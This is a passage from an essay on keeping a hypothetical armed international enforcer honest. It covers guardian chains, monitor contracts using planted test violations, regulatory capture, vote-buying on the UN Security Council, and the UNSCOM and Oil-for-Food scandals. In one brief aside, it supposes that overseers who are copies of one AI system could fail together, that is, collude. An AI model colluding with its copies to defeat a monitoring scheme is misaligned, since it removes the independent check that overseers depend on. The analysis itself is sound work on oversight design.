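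*Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* concludes that a government such as that of the United States may escape Hobbes's dilemma if it is "determinately rule-governed" and if the power to enforce follows the power to decide. The first condition is strict, because the regress starts again if people need a judge to tell them that someone has broken a rule. Procedural rules meet it best. Any officer of the model enforcer can see that an order carries eight votes instead of nine, or that the council's term ran out in March, but very few people can see for themselves whether a particular factory falls under the prohibition. A designer who wants ordinary conduct to uphold the charter should therefore write as many limits as possible as numbers or dates that outsiders can check.

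The second condition is harder for an enforcer to meet. A convention restrains a ruler who depends on the people taking part in it. An enforcer that uses soldiers depends on thousands of people who can refuse orders. But if it uses autonomous weapons that obey whoever holds the right credentials, refusal by everyone else may make no difference, leaving nobody able to uphold the rule.

### Hurwicz's ways out

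Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), distinguishes a "legal" game, which contains only the moves the rules permit, from a "true" game, which contains every move people can actually make, legal or illegal, and its real consequences. Enforcement succeeds when the true game makes illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. Hurwicz does not require this to hold regardless of what others do, because even a normally law-abiding person may find honesty unprofitable when everyone else cheats.

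The model enforcer's charter describes a legal game in which council members vote, inspectors report and the arm carries out orders. In the true game, an inspector may also skip his site visits, a council member may sell her vote, and a commander may lock the council out of its building. Each added overseer can make illegal moves too, so the regress looks infinite, and, as Hurwicz notes, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He thought experience was more encouraging than this logic, and he described several ways a short chain can hold. But he had in mind ordinary societies, where no guardian holds all the force.

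Some rules need no guardian. Hurwicz mentions car park devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and tribes in what is now Washington state that punished offenders by leaving them on an island too far out to swim from. Somebody honest has to install such a device, and the people it restrains must be unable to remove it. Given several years, an armed enforcer could get around almost any physical restraint, so the restraint delays the enforcer but does not end the chain of checkers. If the enforcer would need two years to rebuild a disabled weapon, outsiders have two years to react, provided they can see the rebuilding.

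Hurwicz put more trust in "intervenors", guardians whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money, charisma or public respect to discourage it in others. He thought they were rare but real, and gave the example of judges who sincerely try to apply the constitution. Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, in effect assumed that every guardian is an intervenor when he found it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. An intervenor outside the enforcer would have only her reputation to use against armed men. One inside it would have more leverage, because she could refuse to pass on an order, but a faction planning to seize the enforcer would try to remove such people first. Relying on intervenors is also open to the republican complaint about a kind master, that the people under him still depend on his goodwill.

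Elections can turn the chain of guardians into a loop. Suppose that the officials who enforce a law are corrupt and so are their supervisors, but the supervisors hold elective office. Citizens can then act as third-level guardians by voting the supervisors out, while the first-level officials guard the citizens. Hurwicz assumes that voting is free. Voters must also learn of the corruption, and the losers must leave office. Many people living under the model enforcer could not vote freely even at home. The assumption that losers leave is the least safe. All 190 states could vote to replace the council, and nothing would change if the enforcement arm kept obeying the old one. Locke considered an executive that uses the state's own force to stop the legislature from meeting, and the only remedy he could offer was force.

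Hurwicz argued that ambition can be enough to keep overseers honest, even without intervenors or elections. In his example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests. They had selfish reasons to be honest, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. These rewards came from outside the corrupt agency. The heads of a single enforcer have no higher post to hope for within it, but a designer could supply an outside reward by giving them short terms and sending them back to careers at home.

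Self-interest is a weak restraint on those at the very top. Arvan's *Why Hobbes Cannot Limit the Leviathan* disputes the philosopher Larry May's argument, made on Hobbes's behalf, that sovereigns have good reason to rule fairly. Arvan objects that whether fairness benefits a ruler depends on circumstances, that repressive rulers have prospered for generations, and that in some regimes leniency looks like weakness and invites a coup. Hurwicz did not claim that self-interest always works. He said that much depends on the goal and on people's attitudes towards it, and cited Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a law that nobody ever enforced effectively. A ban on a technology of mass harm starts from a better position in that respect, since far fewer people want such a technology than wanted alcohol.

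Hurwicz's last device needs only three guards. The first watches a treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. If the guards stood in a line instead, the last one could misbehave safely, so the guard before him would have nobody to fear, and so on down to the treasure. A circle has no last guard, so if one or two of the three turn bad, an honest guard is always watching one of them. Suppose each guard has a 10 per cent chance of turning bad. The last guard in a line fails one time in ten, but all three guards in a circle fail together only one time in a thousand, if their failures are independent. Conspiracy would raise that figure, and if the guards are copies of one AI system it could be as high as one in ten.

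The circle also assumes that each guard can stop the misconduct it sees. If the enforcement arm is one of the three guards and has the only weapons, the other two can watch it but not stop it. The circle is the most promising of Hurwicz's devices for a single enforcer, but only if no guard can overpower the rest.

### Paying a monitor to look

None of this explains why a guard who says he watched really did. Watching takes effort, and often only the guard knows whether he did it. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) illustrates this with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Ann is too busy to check. If she pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he reports one without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie but also no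 reason to count.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none, so Bob has to count to know what to report.

The formal version has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Idling is worth 1 to either man. If Robinson monitors, he learns for certain whether Friday worked, and if he idles he learns nothing. The owner secretly gives Friday an instruction, which is to work with probability 0.9 and to shirk with probability 0.1. If the instruction was to work, the owner pays Robinson 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for reporting work. If it was to shirk, the owner pays him 1/0.1, or 10, for reporting shirking. He gets nothing for a wrong report.

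| What Robinson does | Value of idling | Expected pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports truthfully | 0 | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 2 |
| Idles and always reports work | 1 | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 2 |
| Idles and always reports shirking | 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 |

Robinson is indifferent between monitoring and idling, so slightly higher payments are enough to make him prefer monitoring. If the owner raises both payments by a tenth, monitoring yields 2.2 and idling yields 2.1. In general, multiplying the payments by *k* gives 2*k* for monitoring and 1 + *k* for idling, so monitoring is better whenever *k* is greater than 1. Robinson need not monitor every day. If he monitors one day in four, the owner can pay Friday 4 each time Robinson finds him working as instructed. That averages 1 a day, which just makes up for the idling Friday gives up.

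Friday has to shirk occasionally. If he always worked, Robinson could report work without looking, and then Friday would have no reason to work. The owner can come close to perfect compliance but cannot reach it, and the payment for catching Friday rises as he shirks less, from 100 if he shirks one day in a hundred to 1,000 if he shirks one day in a thousand. Rahman points out that the owner can avoid the lost work if, instead of having Friday shirk, he secretly tells him to do something harmless, such as change the colour of his socks.

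The contract stops the regress because the owner already knows the right answer and needs nobody to watch Robinson. Rahman also proves more generally that, with large enough payments, an owner can get as close as desired to the intended behaviour if, for every way of disobeying, somebody can occasionally do something that exposes it. The monitor's own lapses need no separate safeguard, because the owner can penalise any lapse that changes what Robinson reports. If a lapse would not change his reports in any situation, he still catches shirkers as well as he would by monitoring properly, so the owner has no reason to object.

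### Planted violations for the inspectorate

For the model enforcer, a testing office would play Ann's role. It would secretly plant mock violations, such as dummy components of the forbidden device, at one in ten of the sites due for inspection. Suppose a thorough visit takes effort that an inspector values at $1,000. Scaling up Rahman's figures and adding a tenth, the office pays him about $1,222 for correctly reporting a clean site and $11,000 for finding a planted item. A thorough inspector can expect $2,200 a visit. One who stays in his hotel and reports the site clean can expect $1,100 plus leisure he values at $1,000, a total of $2,100.

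Without planted violations, real ones are probably too rare to show which inspectors aren't looking. If one site in a thousand has a real violation, an inspector who never looks has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through 50 visits without filing a wrong report. If violations are planted at one site in ten, that chance falls to about half of one per cent.

The contract needs one change, because the enforcer's inspectors may find real weapons as well as planted ones. In Rahman's model, Friday always follows his instructions, so Robinson never finds shirking that the owner did not order. The office should pay inspectors the same for confirmed real violations as for planted ones. An inspector cannot tell which kind he has found, so he then has the same reason to report both. As soon as his report is on file, and before anyone considers using force, the office must tell the council which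 items it planted.

Real agencies already run similar tests. Rahman cites the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security in the United States and covertly tests its screeners by superimposing images of bombs on their screens or by smuggling weapons. The superimposed images work almost exactly like Ann's trick, because the computer records which bag has the false bomb and the screener can find out only by looking. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the border patrols, which is even closer to the work of the enforcer's inspectors.

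Police integrity tests check honesty more than attention. In the "wallet drop", internal investigators left wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers and checked whether they handed in the full amount. In targeted tests, investigators left cash in illegally parked cars to catch tow-truck drivers accused of stealing, and set up fake gambling dens to see whether officers would sell protection. New York's investigators also placed honest officers inside corruption rings as informants. There were only a few informants, but because no officer knew who they were, they may have deterred many more people than they caught.

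Random tests suit the inspectorate's ordinary work because they give every inspector a reason to be thorough, while targeted tests mainly produce evidence against people already under suspicion. Police departments generally punish officers who fail and do not pay a premium to those who pass. This differs less from Rahman's contract than it appears, because adding a fixed sum to every payment does not change the incentives. A good salary with large deductions for missed items would work as well, until the inspector has no more salary to lose.

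But somebody has to act on the test results. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners' agency had been running covert tests for more than a decade. The department then reassigned the agency's acting head.

### Who sets the tests

Rahman's scheme fails if the monitor and the worker talk. If Friday tells Robinson what his instruction was, Robinson can idle and still report correctly, which gives him 3 instead of 2. On days when the owner wants him to work, Friday can idle too and still collect his pay. Rahman replies that keeping quiet remains an equilibrium, since neither man gains from talking if the other ignores him. He adds that adjusted payments can remove Friday's reason to tell the truth. But he concedes that with one worker no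 payments can stop Robinson from buying the information, so preventing bribery needs other measures. In the model enforcer, a tip-off would be worth $1,000 to an inspector on each visit. The inspectorate's managers would also gain from leaks if the member states judged them by their inspectors' scores, so the people who plant the items should not work for those managers.

The scheme also needs an honest owner. Rahman shows why neither man could take the owner's place. If Friday owned the firm, he would set the secret question himself, and he could avoid paying Robinson by disobeying his own instruction. If Robinson owned it, he would have to pay Friday himself, so he would deny having seen Friday work. Whoever sets the test must not profit from a wrong answer. A council that wanted a pretext for attacking a state could have the testing office plant a device there and never admit that it was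 a test. Because the office's ordinary work is to produce convincing false evidence, it would be one of the most dangerous parts of the enforcer if misused.

Rahman describes a version with a second worker in which "nobody needs to monitor the principal". Robinson, the owner, pays the workers himself and owes them penalties when his report does not match their instructions, so that the payments among the three always add up to zero. He then neither gains nor loses money, and can report the instructions truthfully without losing any. But this depends on Robinson having no stake in the result. Someone who gains nothing by lying may also lose nothing by it, so even a small bribe could be enough to make him lie. An official whose word can set the world's only army in motion will be offered bribes.

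In another of Rahman's versions, nobody has to give secret instructions. Friday chooses at random whether to work, and reports his choice before acting on it. Member states could similarly hide mock violations at their own sites and lodge a sealed statement about each one before the inspectors arrive. With 190 possible testers, no single office could fake the inspectorate's record. States would have to surrender whatever the inspectors found, so that none could pass off a real weapon as a test. The incentives are also more fragile, because testers who choose at random must be indifferent between their options, and even a slight preference for one of them would break the scheme.

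All these contracts work on people who need their pay and repeatedly do the same checkable task. That describes inspectors well but the enforcement arm less well. The testing office could send officers a forged unlawful order and see who refuses, but nobody can safely test whom the arm would obey if the states dismissed the council. A pay deduction would also do little to deter an arm that can take whatever it wants.

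Somebody still has to appoint the testing office, pay it and act on its findings, and the obvious candidate is the body of member states that created the enforcer. Giving the final say to 190 governments is safer than giving it to one chairman, because no single dishonest government could corrupt the tests. But governments can also be persuaded, paid or threatened, and a faction that won over enough of them would control both the tests and the council.

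## Preventing capture by outside factions

A faction could use the model enforcer's army by winning nine votes on the council. A bloc of governments, or companies working through governments, might win those votes with aid, loans or threats. Economists have studied the capture of national regulators for half a century, and researchers have measured how much more money countries receive while they sit on the UN Security Council.

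### Why small groups tend to win

The American economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep competitors out of an industry, which firms struggle to do themselves. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

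Stigler also explained why voters put up with such rules. Limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Few people would study energy policy to save $25, but a large industry that loses a subsidy will work to replace the legislator responsible.

He drew here on the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Olson argued that when everyone in a group benefits from a campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, each has a reason to leave the cost to others. A member will pay for the whole campaign only if its share of the benefit exceeds the cost.

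Suppose five states would gain $10 billion each if the council read the enforcer's prohibition so broadly that it closed their competitors' lawful factories. The other 185 states would lose $100 billion in total, or about $540 million each. If a campaign for that reading cost $1 billion, any of the five would pay for it alone. None of the 185 would pay alone for an equally expensive counter-campaign, although together they have twice as much at stake. They could split the bill for about $5 million each, but someone would have to organise them.

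Groups that lose from capture can resist it if they are organised. Stigler found that states with many livestock relative to their rural population were slower to license vets, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers. Governments have diplomats and regional alliances, so they are better placed to organise than people buying petrol.

Stigler did not explain how an agency gets away with favouring an industry, since politicians who knew everything the agency knew could see the favouritism and stop it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, centres on this gap in knowledge. In their model a firm knows its own costs, the agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress relies on the agency's report. The agency can hide evidence but cannot forge it. A firm with low costs gains if Congress believes they are high, so it will pay the agency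 up to the value of that gain to keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole call this gain the firm's stake, and their main advice is to reduce it.

Suppose a secret plant is worth $2 billion to a state, and hiding any favour to the inspectorate uses up half the favour's value. The state could then offer the inspectorate favours worth up to $1 billion to stay silent, and the members would have to reward an honest report with at least as much. If the charter instead let a first offender convert the plant to lawful use at the members' expense, exposure might cost the state only $200 million, and a reward of $100 million would be enough, though the milder penalty would deter fewer violators.

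The agency in this model can only hide evidence, so it can sell favours only to groups that benefit from other people's ignorance, such as a violator who wants inspectors to look away. The model does not cover a faction that wants a false finding against a rival, even though the testing office could fabricate one.

The economist Roland Vaubel has argued since the 1980s that international bodies are especially exposed to capture, because voters know little about them and have little reason to learn when one country's opinion seldom decides anything there. He also argues that governments can hand such bodies "dirty work" they would not like to defend at home, a point that *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) takes up. Watching the model enforcer would present Olson's problem again, because a government that did it thoroughly would do all the work and share the benefit with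 189 others. Grant and Keohane found that close supervision by states makes the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) comparatively accountable, but the states that supervise a body most closely are also the best placed to capture it.

### How to tell capture from an unwelcome decision

Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who assumes that the winner is the captor will nearly always find one. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think this leads people to diagnose capture far too readily. People often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of railway regulation, because the regulator would come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is only one interested man's prediction. Another standard example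 is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters, supposedly to favour existing stations. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report that listeners and manufacturers wanted the same decision, and that nobody has found evidence of improper pressure.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weak. He tried to use the size of 11 occupations and their concentration in cities to explain when American states began licensing them. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article, though closely identified with regulatory capture, never used the phrase.

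Carpenter and Moss propose a test with three parts. Whoever alleges capture should:

1. describe the public interest in terms that evidence could refute;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest;
3. show that the special interest acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

They accept that this test will miss some real cases, because intent is hard to document. They distinguish weak capture, in which the public still gains from the regulation on balance, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a new agency. They suspect weak capture is common and strong capture rare, and worry that careless accusations of capture get useful agencies abolished.

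The balance is different for an armed enforcer, because a late accusation could be worse than a false one. Weak capture may also grow stronger if the captors can use the enforcer's powers to secure their position. Suspicion should therefore be enough to open an inquiry, while the full test is better suited to deciding whether to punish anyone or replace the institution.

### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

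Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, compared the aid developing countries received while they held one of the Council's ten elected seats with the aid they received in other years. They used data on American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001, and controlled for worldwide changes and regional trends. On average, American aid was 59 per cent higher during a term and UN aid was 8 per cent higher, though the UN increase could be due to chance.

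The timing of the aid makes it unlikely that countries win seats and attract aid for the same reason, such as growing diplomatic skill. American aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, and fell back almost as soon as the term ended. The size of the increase also depended on events that no candidate could have foreseen. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years, but in the busiest third they received nearly 170 per cent more from the United States (about $45 million a year in mid-1990s dollars) and 53 per cent more from the UN (about $8 million).

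Much of the UN increase came through UNICEF, the children's fund, whose executive directors had all been American. A rule against political aid that exempted help for children would still allow such aid through UNICEF.

Dreher and colleagues looked for the same pattern in lending by the IMF, where the United States and its allies hold the largest shares of the votes. Their data cover 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries had an IMF programme in 34 per cent of the years they spent on the Council and in 28 per cent of other years. Allowing for lasting differences between countries reduces the gap to about 4 percentage points. Council members also got easier terms, with an average of 17 policy conditions against 21 for non-members, but this comparison covers only 206 agreements with 38 countries. Council members' loans were no larger than those of non-members.

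Dreher and colleagues, unlike Kuziemko and Werker, found no larger effect in newsworthy years. They suggest that the IMF's main shareholders use its loans to make members owe them a favour in case an important vote comes up. The loans suit this purpose because the Fund pays them in instalments, and its board can withhold the next one.

Neither study shows that money changed a vote. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and sponsors seldom call a vote until they know the result. Dreher and colleagues cannot tell whether donors approach members or members ask for more while they can get it. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* comes closer by using actual Council votes from 1960 to 2015. Allies of the United States received more bilateral aid when they voted with it, countries less close to it received IMF loans when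 they did, and members that voted against it received neither reward. But the United States may have been rewarding countries that would have voted with it anyway.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, these studies are good evidence that powerful states try to influence members, but weak evidence that Council policy changed as a result. Individual cases are mixed. When Yemen opposed the use of force against Iraq in 1990, the American secretary of state, James Baker, sent its ambassador a note calling this "the most expensive vote you have ever cast", according to Dreher and colleagues, and the United States cut off all $70 million of Yemen's aid. In 2003, however, reported promises of rich rewards did not secure nine votes for a second war.

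If the busy-year sums bought votes, nine seats would cost about $480 million a year. This is a rough guide, because those sums bought, at most, support on issues that recipients often cared little about. A government would presumably want far more to authorise an attack on a neighbour. But even a hundred times that estimate, about $48 billion a year, is less than the largest military powers spend on their own forces.

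### Choosing the voting rule

A faction can misuse the model enforcer by commanding it to attack or by stopping it from acting. In a council of *n* seats where a decision needs *q* votes, a faction needs *q* seats to command the enforcer and *n* − *q* + 1 to block it. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, which is 16 for this council, so raising the number of seats needed to command by one lowers the number needed to block by one.

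The last two columns of the table are for a hypothetical faction with a one-in-five chance of holding each seat, independently of the others. That is roughly what would happen if a lottery filled the seats and the faction controlled 38 of the 190 governments.

| Votes needed | Seats to command | Seats to block | Chance that the faction can command | Chance that it can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
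| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.08% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.01% | 6% |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 0.0001% | 35% |

Raising the requirement from 9 votes to 12 makes the faction almost 800 times less likely to be able to order an attack, but about 20 times more likely to be able to protect a violator. The true chances of holding many seats are higher than these, because the money or threats that win over one government often win over its neighbours too.

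The number of votes required should depend on the decision. An unnecessary inspection causes a state some embarrassment and a few days' work, so the council could order one with as few as five votes, and a faction would need 11 seats to prevent it. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because one member's demand to inspect another goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member used this procedure in the treaty's first 25 years, however, so a low threshold does not guarantee that anyone will request an inspection. Destroying a plant kills people and cannot be undone, which is a reason to require 12 votes. Nine votes might be enough to seal one.

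Four governments could then protect a violator from attack, but not from inspectors, seals or publicity. Moss and Carpenter propose, as one remedy for capture, that reviewers examine what an agency fails to do as well as what it does. A rule based on this proposal would require governments that blocked action on a confirmed violation to publish their reasons. It would also send the question to all 190 members, who could override the council with a two-thirds majority of 127 votes.

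Vacancies also make proposals easier to block. If three seats are empty, a proposal still needs nine votes but only 12 members can vote, so four can block it instead of seven.

### Measuring the power of each member

Counting seats is not enough to measure voting power when some members have special rights. The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures how often each member's vote is decisive. If members join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member makes the coalition a winning one.

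On the Security Council, an elected member is decisive only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! ways to order the eight members ahead of it and 6! ways to order the six behind, out of 15! possible orders. Its share of the power is therefore 84 × 8! × 6! / 15!, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have less than 2 per cent, while each permanent member has about 0.196, more than a hundred times as much as an elected one.

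The index leaves unclear why anyone would pay for an elected member's support. Dreher and colleagues suggest that powerful governments want spare votes and the legitimacy of a near-unanimous Council, neither of which the index measures. The index also treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, which ignores lasting alliances between them.

The members of the model enforcer's council have equal rights, so each has an index of one fifteenth, or 6.7 per cent, whatever the voting rule. If some of them always vote together, their power grows faster than their numbers. A bloc of five acts as a single player among ten independent members, so it can arrive in any of 11 positions. It is decisive if four to eight members arrive before it, which is the case in five of those positions, so a third of the seats brings 45 per cent of the power. A bloc of seven has 78 per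 cent. Outsiders should therefore watch for members that always vote together, even if no faction yet has nine seats.

### Filling the seats

Having all the member states elect the holders of the 15 seats lets them refuse a government they distrust, but under simple majority voting a bloc of 96 governments could fill every seat. Requiring a two-thirds majority, as the UN does, makes this harder but lets a third of the members keep a seat empty. Elections also favour rich countries. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states that give more aid are more likely to win a seat. Together with the research on aid to elected members, this finding suggests that money can help a state win a seat and influence whoever holds one.

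Staggered terms slow a takeover. If five seats come up each year for three-year terms, a faction that wins every contest has five seats after one election and ten after two. Under the nine-vote rule, it can't pass decisions alone until the second election, so the other members have a year to notice and respond. Under a 12-vote rule, the faction could block decisions after the first election.

Choosing members by lottery would make it pointless to campaign for a seat and hard to cultivate future members before the draw. A bloc of 96 governments would have about a 30% chance of drawing at least nine seats, whereas it would be nearly certain to win nine in an election it controlled. It would still have about a 70% chance of drawing at least seven, the number needed to block. The main objection is that a lottery could leave out every major military power, and those powers might then refuse to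 disarm or pay. Permanent seats would keep them involved, but a faction could then cultivate the same governments for decades, and a permanent seat with a veto would exempt its holder from the prohibition.

None of these methods protects members once they are in office. Dreher and colleagues warn that reforming who is represented "only changes the names of the players". Kuziemko and Werker suggest insulating elected members from the great powers' money. The model charter could fix each donor's aid to a council member at its average for the three years before the member won its seat, and keep it there until two years after the term ends. Emergencies would need an exception, which an independent relief agency could administer. Trade concessions and private loans would be harder to control.

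A secret ballot would make votes harder to buy, because the buyer could not check how members voted. But nobody can hold governments to account for secret votes. Publishing votes after a delay would not solve the problem, because a buyer could withhold payment until then. Open voting seems better for decisions to use force, since the people the council attacks are entitled to know who ordered the attack.

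### Appointments and money

Stigler thought it useless to lecture captured regulators about their duty. He proposed changing their political support and rewarding them for something other than service to the industry. If the council appoints the heads of the inspectorate and the enforcement arm, any faction with nine seats can fill those posts as well. Appointment by the full membership would be safer, but not if the vote has to be unanimous. From 2017 the United States refused to agree to new judges for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new appeals. A charter can prevent such a gap by having a deputy take over automatically when a post falls vacant. It can also bar two successive heads from the same country or bloc.

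Job security matters as much as the method of appointment. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, campaigned to remove the organisation's director-general, José Bustani. American diplomats had made clear that their country's contribution was in doubt if he stayed. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but his successor stayed in office.

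The model enforcer could be financed in several ways:

- **Compulsory contributions** under a fixed formula are predictable and tie the enforcer to its members. The largest payer can still threaten to stop, so the charter should cap each state's share, perhaps at 5 per cent, and require a reserve big enough to replace the largest contribution for two years.
- **Voluntary contributions** are easier to raise, but donors can choose which projects they pay for, as many do with UN agencies. An inspectorate funded this way might have plenty of money for visits to its donors' rivals.
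- **Fees from inspected industries** would spare taxpayers, at the price of making the inspectorate depend on the companies it inspects.
- **An endowment** would protect the enforcer from every faction, but also from the members as a whole, who would lose one of the few peaceful ways to restrain it.

Compulsory contributions are the best of these safeguards. A faction can pressure the enforcer by withholding money just as effectively as the whole membership can, so the charter could forbid individual states to withhold payment but let a majority of all members cut the budget.

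### Signs that capture has begun

The planted violations that keep inspectors thorough can also reveal favouritism. Inspectors may find few real violations in a bloc because it is law-abiding, but they should find planted ones there as often as anywhere else. Suppose they find 90 per cent of planted violations elsewhere but only 10 out of 20 in one bloc. If they were equally thorough everywhere, the chance of finding 10 or fewer would be less than one in 100,000.

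That would show something is wrong but not who caused it. Every sign of capture could have an innocent explanation, so the charter should say which records will help investigators distinguish capture from innocent causes.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors miss planted items in one bloc | Harder sites or worse staff | Results after the inspection teams swap regions |
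| Aid to council members rises with their terms | A disaster, or more aid for everyone | Aid to similar countries without seats |
| A member votes differently after a new loan | A change of government | Dates and minutes of the loan talks |
| One state keeps blocking appointments | Weak candidates | Its reasons, and whether it rejects everyone |
| A state pays late when a case concerns it | Budget delays at home | Its payments to other organisations |
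| Managers overrule technical staff in one direction | Overcautious staff | A review by experts who do not know which country is involved |

The charter should make an inquiry automatic once two of these signs appear together, because a captured council would not vote to investigate itself.

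## Preventing misuse by the people who run it

A government that cannot win nine votes on the council may still be able to place its own people in the inspectorate. According to American officials, the United States did this in Iraq in the 1990s. Staff can also use their positions to make money, as some did in the UN relief programme that ran alongside the inspections.

### Spying through a weapons inspectorate

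After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and told the CIA which security units were hiding the weapons. According to TIME, the same units also guarded Saddam. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who had become a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners that could pick up the units' radio and mobile phone calls. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks.

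Anyone who listened to these units for news of weapons also learned where Saddam was. According to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site that summarised press reports, the intercepts went to the US National Security Agency, and American intelligence used them to follow him. Later, when UNSCOM began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio, the American agents who installed the equipment added devices that could intercept Iraqi microwave signals, without telling even UNSCOM. To discover this, UNSCOM's chief needed an engineer he trusted to take the equipment apart, since supervising his own staff would not have revealed it.

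The eavesdropping became public through leaks on 6 January 1999, when the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported it using sources in the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, according to the Arms Control Association. *Don't lose heart, Kofi Annan* (Duodu, 1999) quotes the *Post* as writing that Annan had "convincing evidence" that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. Officials replied that the inspectors had listened to the security units because those units controlled the weapons, according to a news report reproduced by Global Policy Forum. That was probably true, but it does not explain why the United States also needed to track Saddam. In March the *Post* reported that the United States had "infiltrated agents and espionage equipment for three years" into the teams, according to Green Left's *Spies in UNSCOM* (2002). Iraq had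 been making this accusation for years, and it never let UNSCOM back in.

A UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with another inspectorate, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors held UN contracts and were paid from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, still could not rule out spies on his team, and promised to send home any he found, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. He later suspected that the United States had bugged him, though he had no conclusive evidence, according to MacAskill's *Blix*.

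After the change in contracts, governments no longer paid inspectors who were supposed to be independent of them. But an inspector who expects to return to a government job still has a reason to please his future employer. Short terms followed by a career at home may suit the heads of the model enforcer, whose decisions are public, but they are less suitable for inspectors who handle secret data. Inspectors should have long careers and pensions that they lose if they pass on information. The inspectorate could accept intelligence from governments but give none back, and engineers from rival states could examine every device before anyone installs it.

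### How Oil-for-Food went wrong

The oil revenue that paid for UNMOVIC came through the Oil-for-Food Programme. From December 1996 the programme let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, but Iraq chose the buyers and the suppliers of the goods. A committee led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, investigated the programme from 2004.

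The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) describes how Iraq used that choice to raise money. In mid-1999 it began charging suppliers for "inland transportation", at rates well above the real cost. A year later it added a fee for "after-sales service", generally 10 per cent of the contract. A supplier selling $1 million of goods could raise the price to $1.1 million, collect the full sum from the UN relief account and pass $100,000 to Iraq as a kickback. From autumn 2000 to autumn 2002, Iraq also charged oil buyers a surcharge, usually between 10 and 30 cents a barrel. Buyers paid it into accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at Iraqi embassies.

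The committee traced kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that supplied goods, and surcharges to those of 139 of the 248 companies that bought oil. Iraq received about $1.55 billion from the kickbacks and $229 million from the surcharges. The committee cautioned that some of these companies may not have known about the payments, because an agent or a later buyer could have made them. Iraq earned much more from smuggling outside the programme, about $10.9 billion according to a CIA estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

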